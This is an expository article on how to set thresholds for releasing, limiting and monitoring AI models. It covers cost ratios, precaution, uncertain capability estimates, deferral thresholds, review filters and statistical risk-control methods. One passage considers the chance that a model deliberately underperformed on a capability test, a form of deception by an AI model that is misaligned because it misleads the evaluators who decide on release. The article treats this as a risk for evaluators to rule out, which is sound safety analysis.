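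In the running example, the expected scores of models with true rates of 20% and 30% are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on 100 independent tasks. With even odds and L = 20, the best cut-off would restrict more than half of the models with a true rate of 20%. If the tasks are clustered, the expected scores are only 1.3 standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off would restrict about 94% of those models.

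The usual scientific convention can fit such decisions badly. Scientists normally assume there is no effect until the data are surprising enough to reject that assumption, and they allow a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the same statistical model, with d′ = 2, a regulator who assumed that AI models were harmless and restricted only 5% of the harmless ones would release 36% of the dangerous ones. If an AI model were equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, that policy would be best only if restricting a harmless one were almost four times as bad as releasing a dangerous one.

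Kaivanto divides the possible answers into three zones. In the red zone, L is high enough for a given d′ to make the cut-off so low that practically any result leads to a restriction, so the regulator should impose the restriction without waiting for a result. In the green zone, L is low enough that practically any result leads to approval. In the amber zone between them, the result could change the decision. Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring there, though whether to wait also depends on what further tests would cost.

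The boundaries depend on how unlikely a surprising result must be before the regulator skips the test. Suppose it bans models without testing them if at most 1% of harmless models would pass. With even prior odds, this red zone begins at a cost ratio of L = 17 for d′ = 1, 775 for d′ = 2, and about 97,000 for d′ = 3. A cost ratio that justifies an outright ban when tests are poor may justify only a strict test once tests improve.

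Kaivanto also uses the model to explain why people with different interests polarise. For members of the public who do not trust the tests at all, d′ is zero and the amber zone disappears. If the prior odds are equal, those who think a false release is even slightly worse than a needless restriction will then want a ban, and those who think the opposite will want no limits.

### Weak and strong precaution

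People who want to restrict AI before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Kaivanto counts more than twenty versions of it and focuses on three.

The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version comes from the 1998 Wingspread Statement, signed by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists. It leaves out cost-effectiveness and puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, gave the US Senate an even stronger version, which would block an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

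Kaivanto reads the weak precautionary principle as describing the red zone, where a false release is much worse than a needless restriction and current tests are poor. There, a regulator that minimises expected cost should act without waiting for better evidence. It still has to count the cost of being wrong and check that the measure's benefits justify its costs.

The stronger versions don't fit the model, because they imply an infinite L. The limit 1/(1 + L) is then zero, and no test could justify release as long as any chance of harm remained. Kaivanto cites an estimate that proof beyond reasonable doubt corresponds to a probability above 99% but below 100%. Requiring a 99% probability that an AI model is safe would correspond to an L of 99, whereas Blackwelder's version, read literally, requires 100%.

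Opponents of precaution often cite an "innovation principle", which Kaivanto finds also has weak and strong forms. The weak form requires regulators to count what society loses when they block something harmless, which is already part of L. The strong form would allow new technology by default and deal with problems later, which the writer Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation. Kaivanto concludes that a regulator can follow the weak forms of both principles, since they correspond to the red and green ends of one formula.

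His argument shows that the weak principles are consistent with each other, but it can't persuade someone who denies that the harm is only finitely bad. Such a person rejects the assumption that enough benefit could make up for a small chance of that harm. They can do so without making an error in the calculation, and they would need a different rule.

### Building the probability from mixed evidence

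The expected-cost rule needs one value of p, but a developer usually has several kinds of evidence, such as a benchmark score, a report from experts who tried to misuse the model, records of past attacks and the opinions of specialists. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining these in a Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are, and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Every node has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. Once the tables are complete, a computer can calculate the probabilities of any node's states and update them when new evidence arrives.

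Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive message to obtain passwords or other information. Its nodes include the AI model's command of language, the credibility of the message and the strength of the email filter, and the outcome is whether an employee opens the malicious email. They list sources that could supply the probabilities. In one experiment they cite, by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated personalised messages, the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional ones. Heiding and colleagues also found that an AI model could detect 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Both findings belong in the network because a model that writes better lures adds less risk if filters improve too.

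When there is little data, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. The more confident the expert is, the larger that number should be. As real data accumulate, they gradually outweigh the expert's estimate.

A network's main advantage over multiplying odds by hand is that it can represent evidence with a shared weakness. Suppose that the prior odds of danger are one to five, and that two tests for a hazardous skill both come back negative. Each test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time if the testers elicited the model's abilities well, but only 20% of the time if they did it badly. There is a 50% chance that they did it well, and harmless models always test negative.

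The same team ran both tests, so if its methods were poor in one, they were poor in the other. A dangerous model therefore passes both with probability 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.325, which makes p 6.1%. With L = 20 and a limit of 4.8%, the developer should hold the model. Treating the tests as independent would lead the developer to release it. The probability of passing any one test is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the probability of passing both would be 0.45² = 0.20, and p would be only 3.9%. In a network, a node for the quality of elicitation, with arrows to both tests, prevents this mistake.

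Nobody has yet built such a network that a developer could rely on. Jackson and colleagues say there is no standard method for translating evaluation results into probabilities, and they present their phishing network only as an illustration. The network would be hard to validate because there are no records of the intolerable outcomes it is supposed to predict. Security companies, whose reports are a major source of data, may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products. The network's structure would also need regular revision as attackers change their methods.

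A network also can't determine what level of risk is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues call that a societal question, not a statistical one, and they want governance rules that specify which probabilities trigger which actions. The expected-cost rule is one way to write such rules, but it requires agreement on L.

### Can anyone estimate L for a general-purpose model?

Kaivanto himself raises the most serious objection to using his model for the largest AI systems, which is that the costs of the two errors cannot be credibly identified. A regulator can list what may go wrong with an AI tool that reads X-rays, but nobody can list all the uses that careful people, careless people and criminals will find for a general-purpose model, or foresee how they will combine it with other tools. Kaivanto therefore thinks general-purpose models are unsuitable for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator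 lets firms try out a product for a limited time on a small scale while both learn what its errors would cost.

Attempts to estimate those costs partly support him. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack into an expected loss per year. For one of the nine, human experts estimated how AI models with given scores on two security benchmarks would change these factors. For the full set, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values. The results suggest that the AI available at the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

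The nine experts in the human study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities of success. Their estimates also diverged more for harder benchmark tasks, the level that the most capable models have reached. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers partly to let experts see where they disagree.

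*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the expected cyber harm from several release options with a proposed acceptable range. It finds that, as of June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models has expected harm clearly below that range. Access for trusted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that the safeguards work. But the inputs are assumed scenarios, and the paper presents its method as more important than its dollar figures.

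Both projects cover only cyberattacks. A general-purpose model may also help someone make a pathogen or run a fraud, and its benefits are at least as varied, so its full L is less certain than either project's figures.

One reply is that the developer needs only to know which side of a line L falls on. Rearranging the rule, release is the better choice whenever L is below (1 − p)/p. For the running example, the turning point depends on what the testers assume about their own test:

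| Assumption about the test | Chance the true rate exceeds 30% | Release if L is below | Same, by the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, no elicitation gap | 0.6% | 160 | 70 |
| Clustered tasks, no elicitation gap | 7.5% | 12 | 7 |
| Independent tasks, better elicitation would raise success by a quarter | 16% | 5 | 4 |
| Clustered tasks, better elicitation would raise success by a quarter | 28% | 2.5 | 2 |

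Suppose one adviser puts L at 15 and another at 60. Both would release the model if the tasks are independent and hold it if they are clustered, so they would do better to find out how similar the tasks are than to argue about L. If better elicitation would raise success by a quarter, anyone whose L is above about 5 would hold the model, whatever they think about the clustering.

This works less well when people disagree about whose losses count. With clustered tasks, the developer described earlier would release the model based on its private L of 5, but the public's L of 20 would require holding it. Kaivanto expects interest groups to contest the costs in any real application, and more testing can't settle that dispute.

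The reply is also weaker for very high cost ratios. At L = 100, with independent tasks, the bell-curve calculation leads to release and the exact one to a hold. The decision then depends on the far tail of the distribution, where approximations are worst. Errors not included in the standard error matter even more at such ratios. Suppose that after a low score the testers still think there is a 5% chance that the model deliberately underperformed, and that if it did, it has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Then p is at least 2.5%, and for any L above 39 the developer would have to hold the model however low it scored. Agreeing on a range for L would not help someone who thinks a false release could kill millions of people much, since almost any L they could defend would be far above 39. The decision would depend instead on whether the testers could rule out deliberate underperformance.

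## How should a limit be set when the setting is a matter of degree?

When a developer can turn a setting up or down, such as how long an agent may work unattended or how sensitive a filter is, the size of an error matters as well as whether there is one, unlike in a simple choice between releasing a model and holding it back. A time limit that is an hour too long usually does less damage than one that is a day too long.

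### The quantile rule

Suppose a firm lets an agent take on tasks up to x hours long, and the longest tasks it can handle take Y hours. If x is above Y, the firm loses c_over for each hour of excess. If x is below Y, it loses c_under for each hour of useful work it holds back. The firm doesn't know Y, but it has some idea how likely each value is. Let F(x) be the probability that Y is below x.

Now imagine raising the limit by one minute. With probability F(x), the limit is already too high and the extra minute adds to the damage. Otherwise the extra minute recovers some useful work. The firm should keep raising the limit while the expected loss from another minute is smaller than the expected gain, and stop where c_over × F(x) = c_under × (1 − F(x)). This gives

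F(x) = c_under/(c_under + c_over).

If each hour of error is nine times as bad when the limit is too high as when it is too low, the best limit is the 10th percentile (the 0.1 quantile) of the estimated capability, which is the value that the true capability has a 10% chance of falling below. If the two errors are equally bad, the best limit is the median. A newspaper seller can use the same formula to decide how many copies to order when an unsold copy and a missed sale have different costs.

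If L is c_over divided by c_under, the quantile is 1/(1 + L). This is the same limit as in the rule for releasing a model, because deciding whether to allow each extra minute is a small release decision.

The same quantile is still best if costs are proportional to the error on another increasing scale, such as the logarithm, instead of the error in hours. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general result. This helps with task lengths, since going from one hour to two may matter as much as going from ten to twenty.

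### Two cautious readings of one interval

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR doesn't trust the figure, so it serves here only to illustrate how much the purpose of a limit matters. In this illustration, 11.3 hours is the median, and the true value has a 95% chance of lying within the interval. On each side of the median, the logarithm of the horizon follows half a bell curve, fitted so that 2.5% of the probability lies below 5 hours and 2.5% above 40. One standard deviation is then a factor of 1.52 downwards and 1.91 upwards.

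A firm that relies on the agent needs a cautiously low figure, while a developer that builds safeguards against misuse needs a cautiously high one. The developer has to decide the longest attack, measured in hours of expert work, that it will assume the model can carry out. The table gives the best figure for each.

| Worse error costs this many times the other | Figure for reliance | Figure for danger |
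|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 3 | 8.5 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 9 | 6.6 hours | 26 hours |
| 20 | 5.6 hours | 33 hours |
| 39 | 5 hours | 40 hours |
| 100 | 4.3 hours | 51 hours |

At a ratio of nine, one cautious figure is nearly four times the other, although both come from the same test of the same model. The danger figure is much further from the median because the interval extends further above the median than below it. The ends of the 95% interval correspond to a ratio of 39.

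The best limit depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of an error, as well as on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If doubling an error makes it four times as bad, the best figure is a statistic called an expectile. When one kind of error is nine times as bad as the other, the expectile is about 9.3 hours for reliance and 24 for danger. The reliance figure rises because the true horizon might be 40 hours or more, and squaring gives that much lost work an extremely large weight. Squaring seems an odd assumption for lost working time, where the harm normally grows in proportion to the hours lost.

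With equal costs and squared errors, the best single number is the mean, about 14.5 hours, instead of the median, 11.3. An evaluator asked for a "best estimate" can't know which to report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* argues that anyone who asks for a single number should state in advance how errors will be scored or name the quantity they want, such as a particular percentile. The paper's first choice is the whole probability distribution, from which the firm and the safeguards team could each take the percentile they need.

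### A 50% horizon is not a safe limit

Even 6.6 hours would be an unsafe limit for unattended work, because it is a cautious estimate of the task length at which the model fails half the time. METR (2026) explains that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, and that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The success rate a firm needs follows from its costs. If a failed task costs k times what a successful one saves, delegation saves money on average only when the chance of success is above k/(1 + k). For example, if a failure costs 49 times what a success saves, the chance of success must be above 98%.

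If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds 80% of the time on 2.8-hour tasks, 90% on 75-minute tasks, and 98% on 14-minute tasks. Requiring 90% reliability instead of 50% shortens the limit far more than using the 10th percentile of the horizon estimate instead of the median.

Taking a low percentile of the horizon and also requiring a high success rate counts the same losses twice. A firm that loses nine times as much from a failure as it gains from a success would take the 10th percentile of the horizon, 6.6 hours, and then require 90% success, which gives a limit of 44 minutes. If the firm instead averages the success rate over every horizon the interval allows, it reaches 90% at about 74 minutes. That is almost the same limit as if it knew that the horizon was 11.3 hours, because the chance that the model is better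 than expected nearly makes up for the chance that it is worse. The averaged success rate is the better guide when each failed task does its own damage, while the percentile rule suits damage that depends on how far a limit exceeds the model's capability.

Both calculations depend on the shape of the success curve, which testers know poorly. METR reports that for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Its standard curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can appear to have become less reliable on easy ones. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could reach 99% and every model's horizon would be measured as zero. The 14-minute figure above therefore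 comes from extending a curve into a range where there is little data to check it.

Task length, measured by how long a person would take, also differs from the agent's running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a 75-minute timer gives it enough time for tasks that would take a person five hours. On the curve assumed above, it would fail about three in ten of those.

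The kind of task may matter more than its length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can recognise the tasks the agent always fails would do better to withhold them than to shorten every task. Horizons also vary between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks, so a limit measured on one kind of work may be useless for another.

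### When should a machine hand over to a person?

A machine can also decide case by case whether to act. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studies robots that use a classifier to recognise what is happening around them. The classifier produces a label and an uncertainty score. The robot acts on the label if the score is no higher than a threshold τ, and otherwise defers to a fallback, such as waiting.

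For choosing τ, Gaus and colleagues propose minimising

J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ)).

Coverage, Cov(τ), is the share of cases in which the robot acts at threshold τ, and Risk(τ) is its error rate in those cases. C_err is the cost of an error, and C_def is the cost of a deferral. Raising τ slightly makes the robot act in some additional cases. Each saves one deferral but risks an error, so the best threshold is where the chance of error in the added cases equals C_def/C_err. If an error costs 20 times as much as a deferral, the robot should act only when the chance of error is below 5%.

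Gaus and colleagues tried ratios from 0.5 to 20. At the low end, the best threshold was 1.0, which lets the robot act in every case. At 20, it was 0.236, which makes the robot defer often. These thresholds are values of an uncertainty score, not probabilities of error, so they can't be copied from one system to another. Letting the robot act in 80% of cases required a threshold of 0.476 on one dataset and 0.014 on another.

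On three datasets of recorded human activities, the classifiers were right about 46%, 63.5% and 96.5% of the time. On the middle one, EGO4D, acting on every label gave an error rate of 36.5%. Acting only on the tenth of labels with the highest confidence cut this to 19.9%. That is a large improvement, but if an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, acting on that tenth is still nearly four times as bad as deferring all of it. Acting on those labels as a group is worthwhile only if an error is less than about five times as bad as a deferral.

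Gaus and colleagues also compared seven ways of computing the uncertainty score, some of which needed much more computation than others. When the robot acted in the same share of cases under each method, all seven led to almost the same decisions. The choice of threshold mattered much more. In a simulation, a robot had to steer left, right or straight ahead through a narrow passage. As it acted more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35% and its average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. These collision rates do not describe any real robot, because the simulation assigned the seven EGO4D activities to the three directions by an arbitrary rule.

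The formula assigns every deferral the same cost, which assumes the fallback never fails. When Gaus and colleagues changed the fallback from waiting safely to driving straight ahead, collisions and costs rose substantially. A person who takes over can also fail, especially with little warning, and a developer that ignores this will make the threshold too strict.

A stricter threshold also does little about situations missing from the classifier's training data. When Gaus and colleagues left some activities out of the EGO4D training data, the classifier's average confidence was higher for the unfamiliar activities (73.8%) than for the familiar ones (66.3%). A confidence threshold would therefore have sent a person fewer of the cases that most needed human review. For an AI agent, such a threshold helps only if confidence falls when the agent is likely to be wrong.

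### Filters and the people behind them

When a filter sends suspicious requests to human reviewers, its sensitivity also affects how the reviewers behave. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026), in *Partial VOROS*, examine the same problem in hospital alarms that warn of a patient's decline. A missed decline is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to make the alarm sensitive. But staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the genuine ones too. The paper cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, in which the median respondent wanted at least 28.5% of alarms to be genuine.

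Suppose an AI developer receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and that missing a dangerous request is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Under the rule for errors of unequal severity, the developer flags any request with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Suppose this setting catches 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and also flags 2,000 harmless ones, so that only about 4% of flags are correct. A less sensitive setting that catches 60 and flags 150 harmless requests would just meet the physicians' standard, but would miss 30 more dangerous requests every day.

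If reviewers read every flagged request equally carefully, the sensitive setting is better. The less sensitive setting misses 30 more dangerous requests, which is as bad as 3,000 false alarms, and it avoids only 1,850 false alarms. But if tired reviewers approve more than a third of the flagged requests without reading them, the sensitive setting stops fewer dangerous requests than the less sensitive one. The developer would have to measure how often reviewers do this to find out which setting is safer.

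Ratigan and colleagues treat the number of alarms that staff can handle as a second constraint. If reviewers could read only 80 requests a day, even a perfect filter would have to let 20 of the 100 dangerous ones through. Changing the filter's sensitivity could not solve that. The developer would need more reviewers or a way to block the clearest cases automatically.

### When greater caution loosens the setting

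All these rules minimise the average loss. People who worry about disasters may prefer to minimise the loss in the worst outcomes, even if the average is somewhat higher. A common measure for this is conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst 20%, 5% or 1% of outcomes. Choosing a smaller share reflects a greater aversion to risk.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) proves that greater risk aversion need not lead to a stricter setting. In the paper's model, a classifier flags a case when its score is above a threshold, and the costs of a missed case and a false alarm vary between scenarios. The best threshold balances the two errors using only their costs in the worst scenarios. As risk aversion grows, fewer scenarios count as the worst. If those that remain have a different cost ratio, the threshold moves, and it can either rise or fall.

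In an invented example, a developer can give its filter a loose or a strict setting. The loose setting produces 100 needless blocks and 10 misses a year, and the strict one produces 300 needless blocks and 5 misses. The harm from each error depends on which of three kinds of year it is. In an ordinary year, a needless block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 80. In a patching emergency, when thousands of firms need the model's help to repair a newly discovered flaw, a needless block does 6 units and a miss still does 80. In a year with a major criminal campaign, a needless block does 1 unit and a miss does 800.

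| Kind of year | Probability | Loss with loose filter | Loss with strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 900 | 700 |
| Patching emergency | 18% | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| Criminal campaign | 2% | 8,100 | 4,300 |
| **Average of all years** | | 1,134 | **1,042** |
| **Average of the worst 20%** | | **2,070** | 2,410 |
| **Average of the worst 2%** | | 8,100 | **4,300** |

A developer that minimises the average loss chooses the strict filter. One that focuses on the worst fifth of years chooses the loose filter, because most of those years involve patching emergencies. One concerned only with the worst 2% of years chooses the strict filter.

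The strict filter prevents five misses but adds 200 needless blocks, so it is worthwhile when a miss costs more than 40 times as much as a needless block. The ratio of the two costs is about 50 averaged over all years, 28 in the worst fifth of years, and 800 in the worst 2%. The strict filter is therefore worthwhile on average, not worthwhile in the worst fifth, and worthwhile again in the worst 2%. If a bad year multiplied both costs by the same amount, the ratio would stay the same and risk aversion would not affect the setting. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki describe a similar reversal for a hospital that first raises its diagnostic threshold to save scarce supplies and then, as it becomes more averse to risk, lowers it to stop an epidemic.

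In Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's main case study, on AI that screens mammograms for breast cancer, risk aversion makes the system flag more examinations, as expected. The setting that minimises average loss flags 0.8% of examinations and finds 16% of cancers. The setting that minimises average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios flags 15.9% and finds 67%, because a missed cancer costs 10 times as much as a false alarm on average but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios.

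These costs include the provider's compensation payments but not the patient's own loss, and the study assumes that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. Counting the harm to all patients would raise the average cost ratio and make the setting stricter, even if the provider were not averse to risk. If that ratio reached 82, minimising the average loss would give the same setting as the study's risk-averse rule. A provider that adopts a risk-averse rule may therefore be partly correcting for harm that its accounts leave out.

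Advice to "be cautious" can therefore lead two careful teams to opposite settings. In the filter example, a team thinking of firms waiting to patch their systems would loosen the filter, while a team thinking of criminals would tighten it. To be useful, the advice has to specify which scenarios it covers and how much harm each error would do in them.

Asking for quantities that someone can check also helps. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* proves that no scoring rule can reliably reward forecasters for reporting their true conditional value-at-risk, whereas suitable rules exist for quantiles. A regulator that asked developers for their 95th-percentile loss could later rank their forecasts against what happened, but it would have no suitable score for ranking forecasts of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is a conditional value-at-risk.

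## How can the worse error be capped without pricing it?

People who can't agree on the cost of a false release may still agree on how often they would tolerate one. Without estimating L, they can set a limit on that error, such as a 5% chance of releasing a model that is above the threshold, and then choose the least restrictive setting that stays within the limit.

Neyman and Pearson developed this approach in the 1930s. Of all the tests that make the worse error at most 5% of the time, they looked for the one that makes the other error least often. For a test that counts solved tasks, this is a cut-off on the score, and the developer treats a model as dangerous unless its score is low enough to make that implausible. A model with a true success rate of 30% solves 22 or fewer of 100 independent tasks in 4.8% of tests, and 23 or fewer in 7.5%. In the running example, the highest cut-off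 within a 5% limit is therefore 22, and the developer may release the model that solved 20.

The limit does not restrict how common the other error may be. A cut-off of 22 holds back 26% of models with a true rate of 20% and 71% of those with a true rate of 25%, even though both rates are below the threshold.

The share of released models that are dangerous can exceed a 5% limit. Suppose half of the models a developer tests are dangerous, with a true rate of 30%, and the other half have a true rate of 20%. With a cut-off of 22, about 6% of the models it releases are dangerous. If nine in ten of the models it tests are dangerous, the figure is 37%. The limit doesn't depend on prior odds, which helps when nobody can agree on them, but it gives less protection than people may expect when most models are dangerous.

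A limit that made sense with a poor test can also be too lax with a good one. Suppose harmless and dangerous models are equally common, and their scores form two bell curves four standard deviations apart. A cut-off that lets through 5% of the dangerous models restricts only 0.9% of the harmless ones. Moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the curves would make both rates 2.3%. Anyone who thinks a false release is the worse error should prefer the midpoint, but a developer that only has to meet the 5% limit has no reason to move the cut-off.

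### Guard bands in measurement and manufacturing

JCGM 106, a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, covers how to judge whether an item meets its specification when the measurement is uncertain. Under its guarded acceptance rule, the inspector accepts an item only if the measured value is inside the specification by at least a set margin, called the guard band.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, work out such a band for factories. A manufacturer often approves a supplier's process only if its capability index, which measures how comfortably the output fits within the specified dimensions, is at least 1.33. The supplier estimates the index from a sample of perhaps 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang approve the process only if

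estimated index ≥ 1.33 + k × standard error.

The manufacturer relies on the capability, so the cut-off is set k standard errors above the required index of 1.33. With k = 0, a process whose true index is exactly 1.33 has about a 50% chance of approval in large samples. Setting k to 1.645 lowers that chance to 5%, and setting it to 2.326 lowers it to 1%. Under the paper's formula for the standard error, a supplier that measures 32 parts must reach an estimated index of about 1.69 to pass at the 5% level, while one that measures 200 parts needs only about 1.46. The guard band therefore gives suppliers a reason to measure more parts.

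The same k can come from a tolerated error rate or from a cost ratio, so a limit on the error rate always implies some cost ratio, as the 95% bound implied a ratio of 19. With a limit, people have to agree first on the tolerated error rate instead of the cost ratio.

Jiang and Yang report that when a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, their guard band cuts the expected loss by 93% in simulated tests of 32 parts. That figure is for a process exactly at the requirement of 1.33. They define such a process as capable, but their calculation treats approving it as an error. The reduction is realistic for a process just below the requirement. For one exactly at it, the guard band increases the expected loss, since their figures imply that it rejects about 97% of such processes, compared with 60% under the plain threshold.

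Guard bands have also been used to evaluate AI. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested models that locate a person in a mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, measured with a smartphone. A model can send people astray by placing them in a part of the mine that is no longer accessible. Random guessing would make this error 56% of the time. Platte and colleagues set their ceiling for the error at half that rate, 28%, and call the difference between the two rates a guard band.

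Platte and colleagues also account for luck in training. The same training recipe produces a better or worse model each time, and a user gets only one. They trained each candidate many times and based the decision on the weak runs. At least 95% of the runs must stay under the ceiling, and the 5th percentile of precision must be several times what guessing would achieve. When they tested one candidate on recordings made 34 months after the training data, its 5th percentile of precision over 299 runs was 0.39, or 16.5 times the chance level. Another candidate easily passed a test based on its average, but its 5th percentile was less than a tenth of the chance level.

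Half the chance rate is a round fraction, not a multiple of the standard error, so this guard band doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Platte and colleagues acknowledge that they applied a guard band only to the ceiling and compared the estimated precision directly with its threshold.

### Testing settings from the strictest to the loosest

A guard band works for a single yes-or-no decision, but choosing the best-looking of many settings makes a false release much more likely. If a developer tests ten settings that all slightly exceed the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

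Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues offered a general solution in *Learn then Test* (2022). One version, called fixed-sequence testing, has four steps:

1. List the settings from the strictest to the loosest before looking at the results.
2. Collect held-out cases, meaning cases that nobody used to train or tune the system.
3. Starting with the strictest setting, calculate how likely a result at least this good would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. This is the p-value. If it is 5% or less, the setting passes.
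4. Stop at the first failure and use the last setting that passed.

Suppose an insurer has an agent that settles small claims. The agent settles a claim alone if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person. The insurer wants the agent to be wrong on at most 5% of the claims it settles alone, and has 200 held-out claims with known correct answers.

| Confidence needed to act alone | Claims settled alone | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
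|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0.017 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.016 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 160 | 5 | 3.1% | 0.18 | Fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 190 | 9 | 4.7% | Not tested | |

The first p-value is 0.95⁸⁰, the chance of 80 correct settlements in a row from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The insurer would choose the 0.95 setting. The third setting fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because an agent with a true error rate of 5% would make five or fewer errors in 160 claims about 18% of the time. To approve it, the insurer would need roughly 400 claims with the same observed error rate.

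Testing the settings in order keeps the total risk of approving a bad one to at most 5%. The insurer can approve a bad setting only if the first one in the list that really breaks the limit passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Later settings can't add to the risk, since the insurer reaches them only after that first mistake. The usual alternative is to divide the 5% equally among all the settings. With ten settings, each would have to pass at 0.5%, and none of those in the table would.

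Stopping at the first failure can end testing too early, because the strictest setting usually has the fewest cases. At a 5% limit and 5% significance, a setting needs at least 59 cases to pass, even with no errors. If the agent had settled only 40 claims at the 0.99 setting, that setting would have failed without a single error, and the insurer would never have reached the 0.95 setting. The insurer should start the list at a setting that covers enough cases.

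The limit also applies to the average error rate over all claims the agent settles alone, so easy claims can keep the average low while the agent does worse on harder ones. Lowering the required confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 added 40 claims, and the agent got four of them wrong. Even with enough data to approve that setting, the insurer might not want the agent to settle claims it gets wrong 10% of the time.

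### Limiting the average instead

Conformal risk control, which an overlapping group of researchers published in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee and usually allows a looser setting. For errors that either happen or don't, the developer chooses the loosest setting for which

(errors + 1)/(number of held-out cases + 1) ≤ limit.

The added 1 counts the next case as an error. In the insurer's example, the 0.80 setting gives (9 + 1)/(200 + 1), or just under 5%, so the insurer could move the setting two steps further than before.

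Part of the difference arises because conformal risk control measures errors as a share of all 200 claims, including those that went to a person. But fixed-sequence testing would stop at the same point even if it counted errors that way, because five errors in 200 give a p-value of 0.06. The rest of the difference comes from the guarantee. If a thousand insurers each calibrated an agent by conformal risk control, their true error rates would average no more than 5%, but many could be above it. A setting with a true error rate of 6% would pass nearly a quarter of the time. With fixed-sequence testing, we should expect no more than one insurer in twenty to end up above the limit.

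A guarantee that holds on average suits a regulator that cares about total harm across many similar firms. A single hospital would probably prefer the stronger guarantee, since other hospitals' low error rates don't help its own patients.

In its basic form, conformal risk control also requires a measure of error that never rises as the setting gets stricter. Errors as a share of all claims meet that condition, but the error rate among claims the agent settles alone may not. An agent that settled ten of the 200 claims and got nine wrong would pass the test above, because its errors would be only 4.5% of all claims.

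The name "conformal risk control" doesn't identify which guarantee a method gives. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses it for a scan from strict to loose thresholds that gives the stronger, high-probability guarantee. A buyer offered a "conformal" guarantee should ask whether the limit holds on average or for their particular installation, and whether it counts all cases or only those in which the machine acts.

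*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses an average limit to decide which trained controllers may run an industrial plant. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated stress scenarios, such as noisy sensors or delayed signals. A separate model predicts each controller's failure risk, and the system adds a safety margin based on results for 500 other controllers. It approves a controller if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%. Otherwise, it abstains, and a conventional controller keeps running the plant.

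In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The system approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers and abstained on the rest.

The guarantee is looser than these results suggest. It allows up to a 10% chance that a tested controller is both unsafe and approved, whereas the 4.4% figure covers only approved controllers. If 20 out of 100 controllers were approved and 10 of those were unsafe, the system would meet the limit even though half its approvals were wrong. If fewer than 10% of all controllers are unsafe, approving every controller also meets the limit.

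### How much work do such limits allow?

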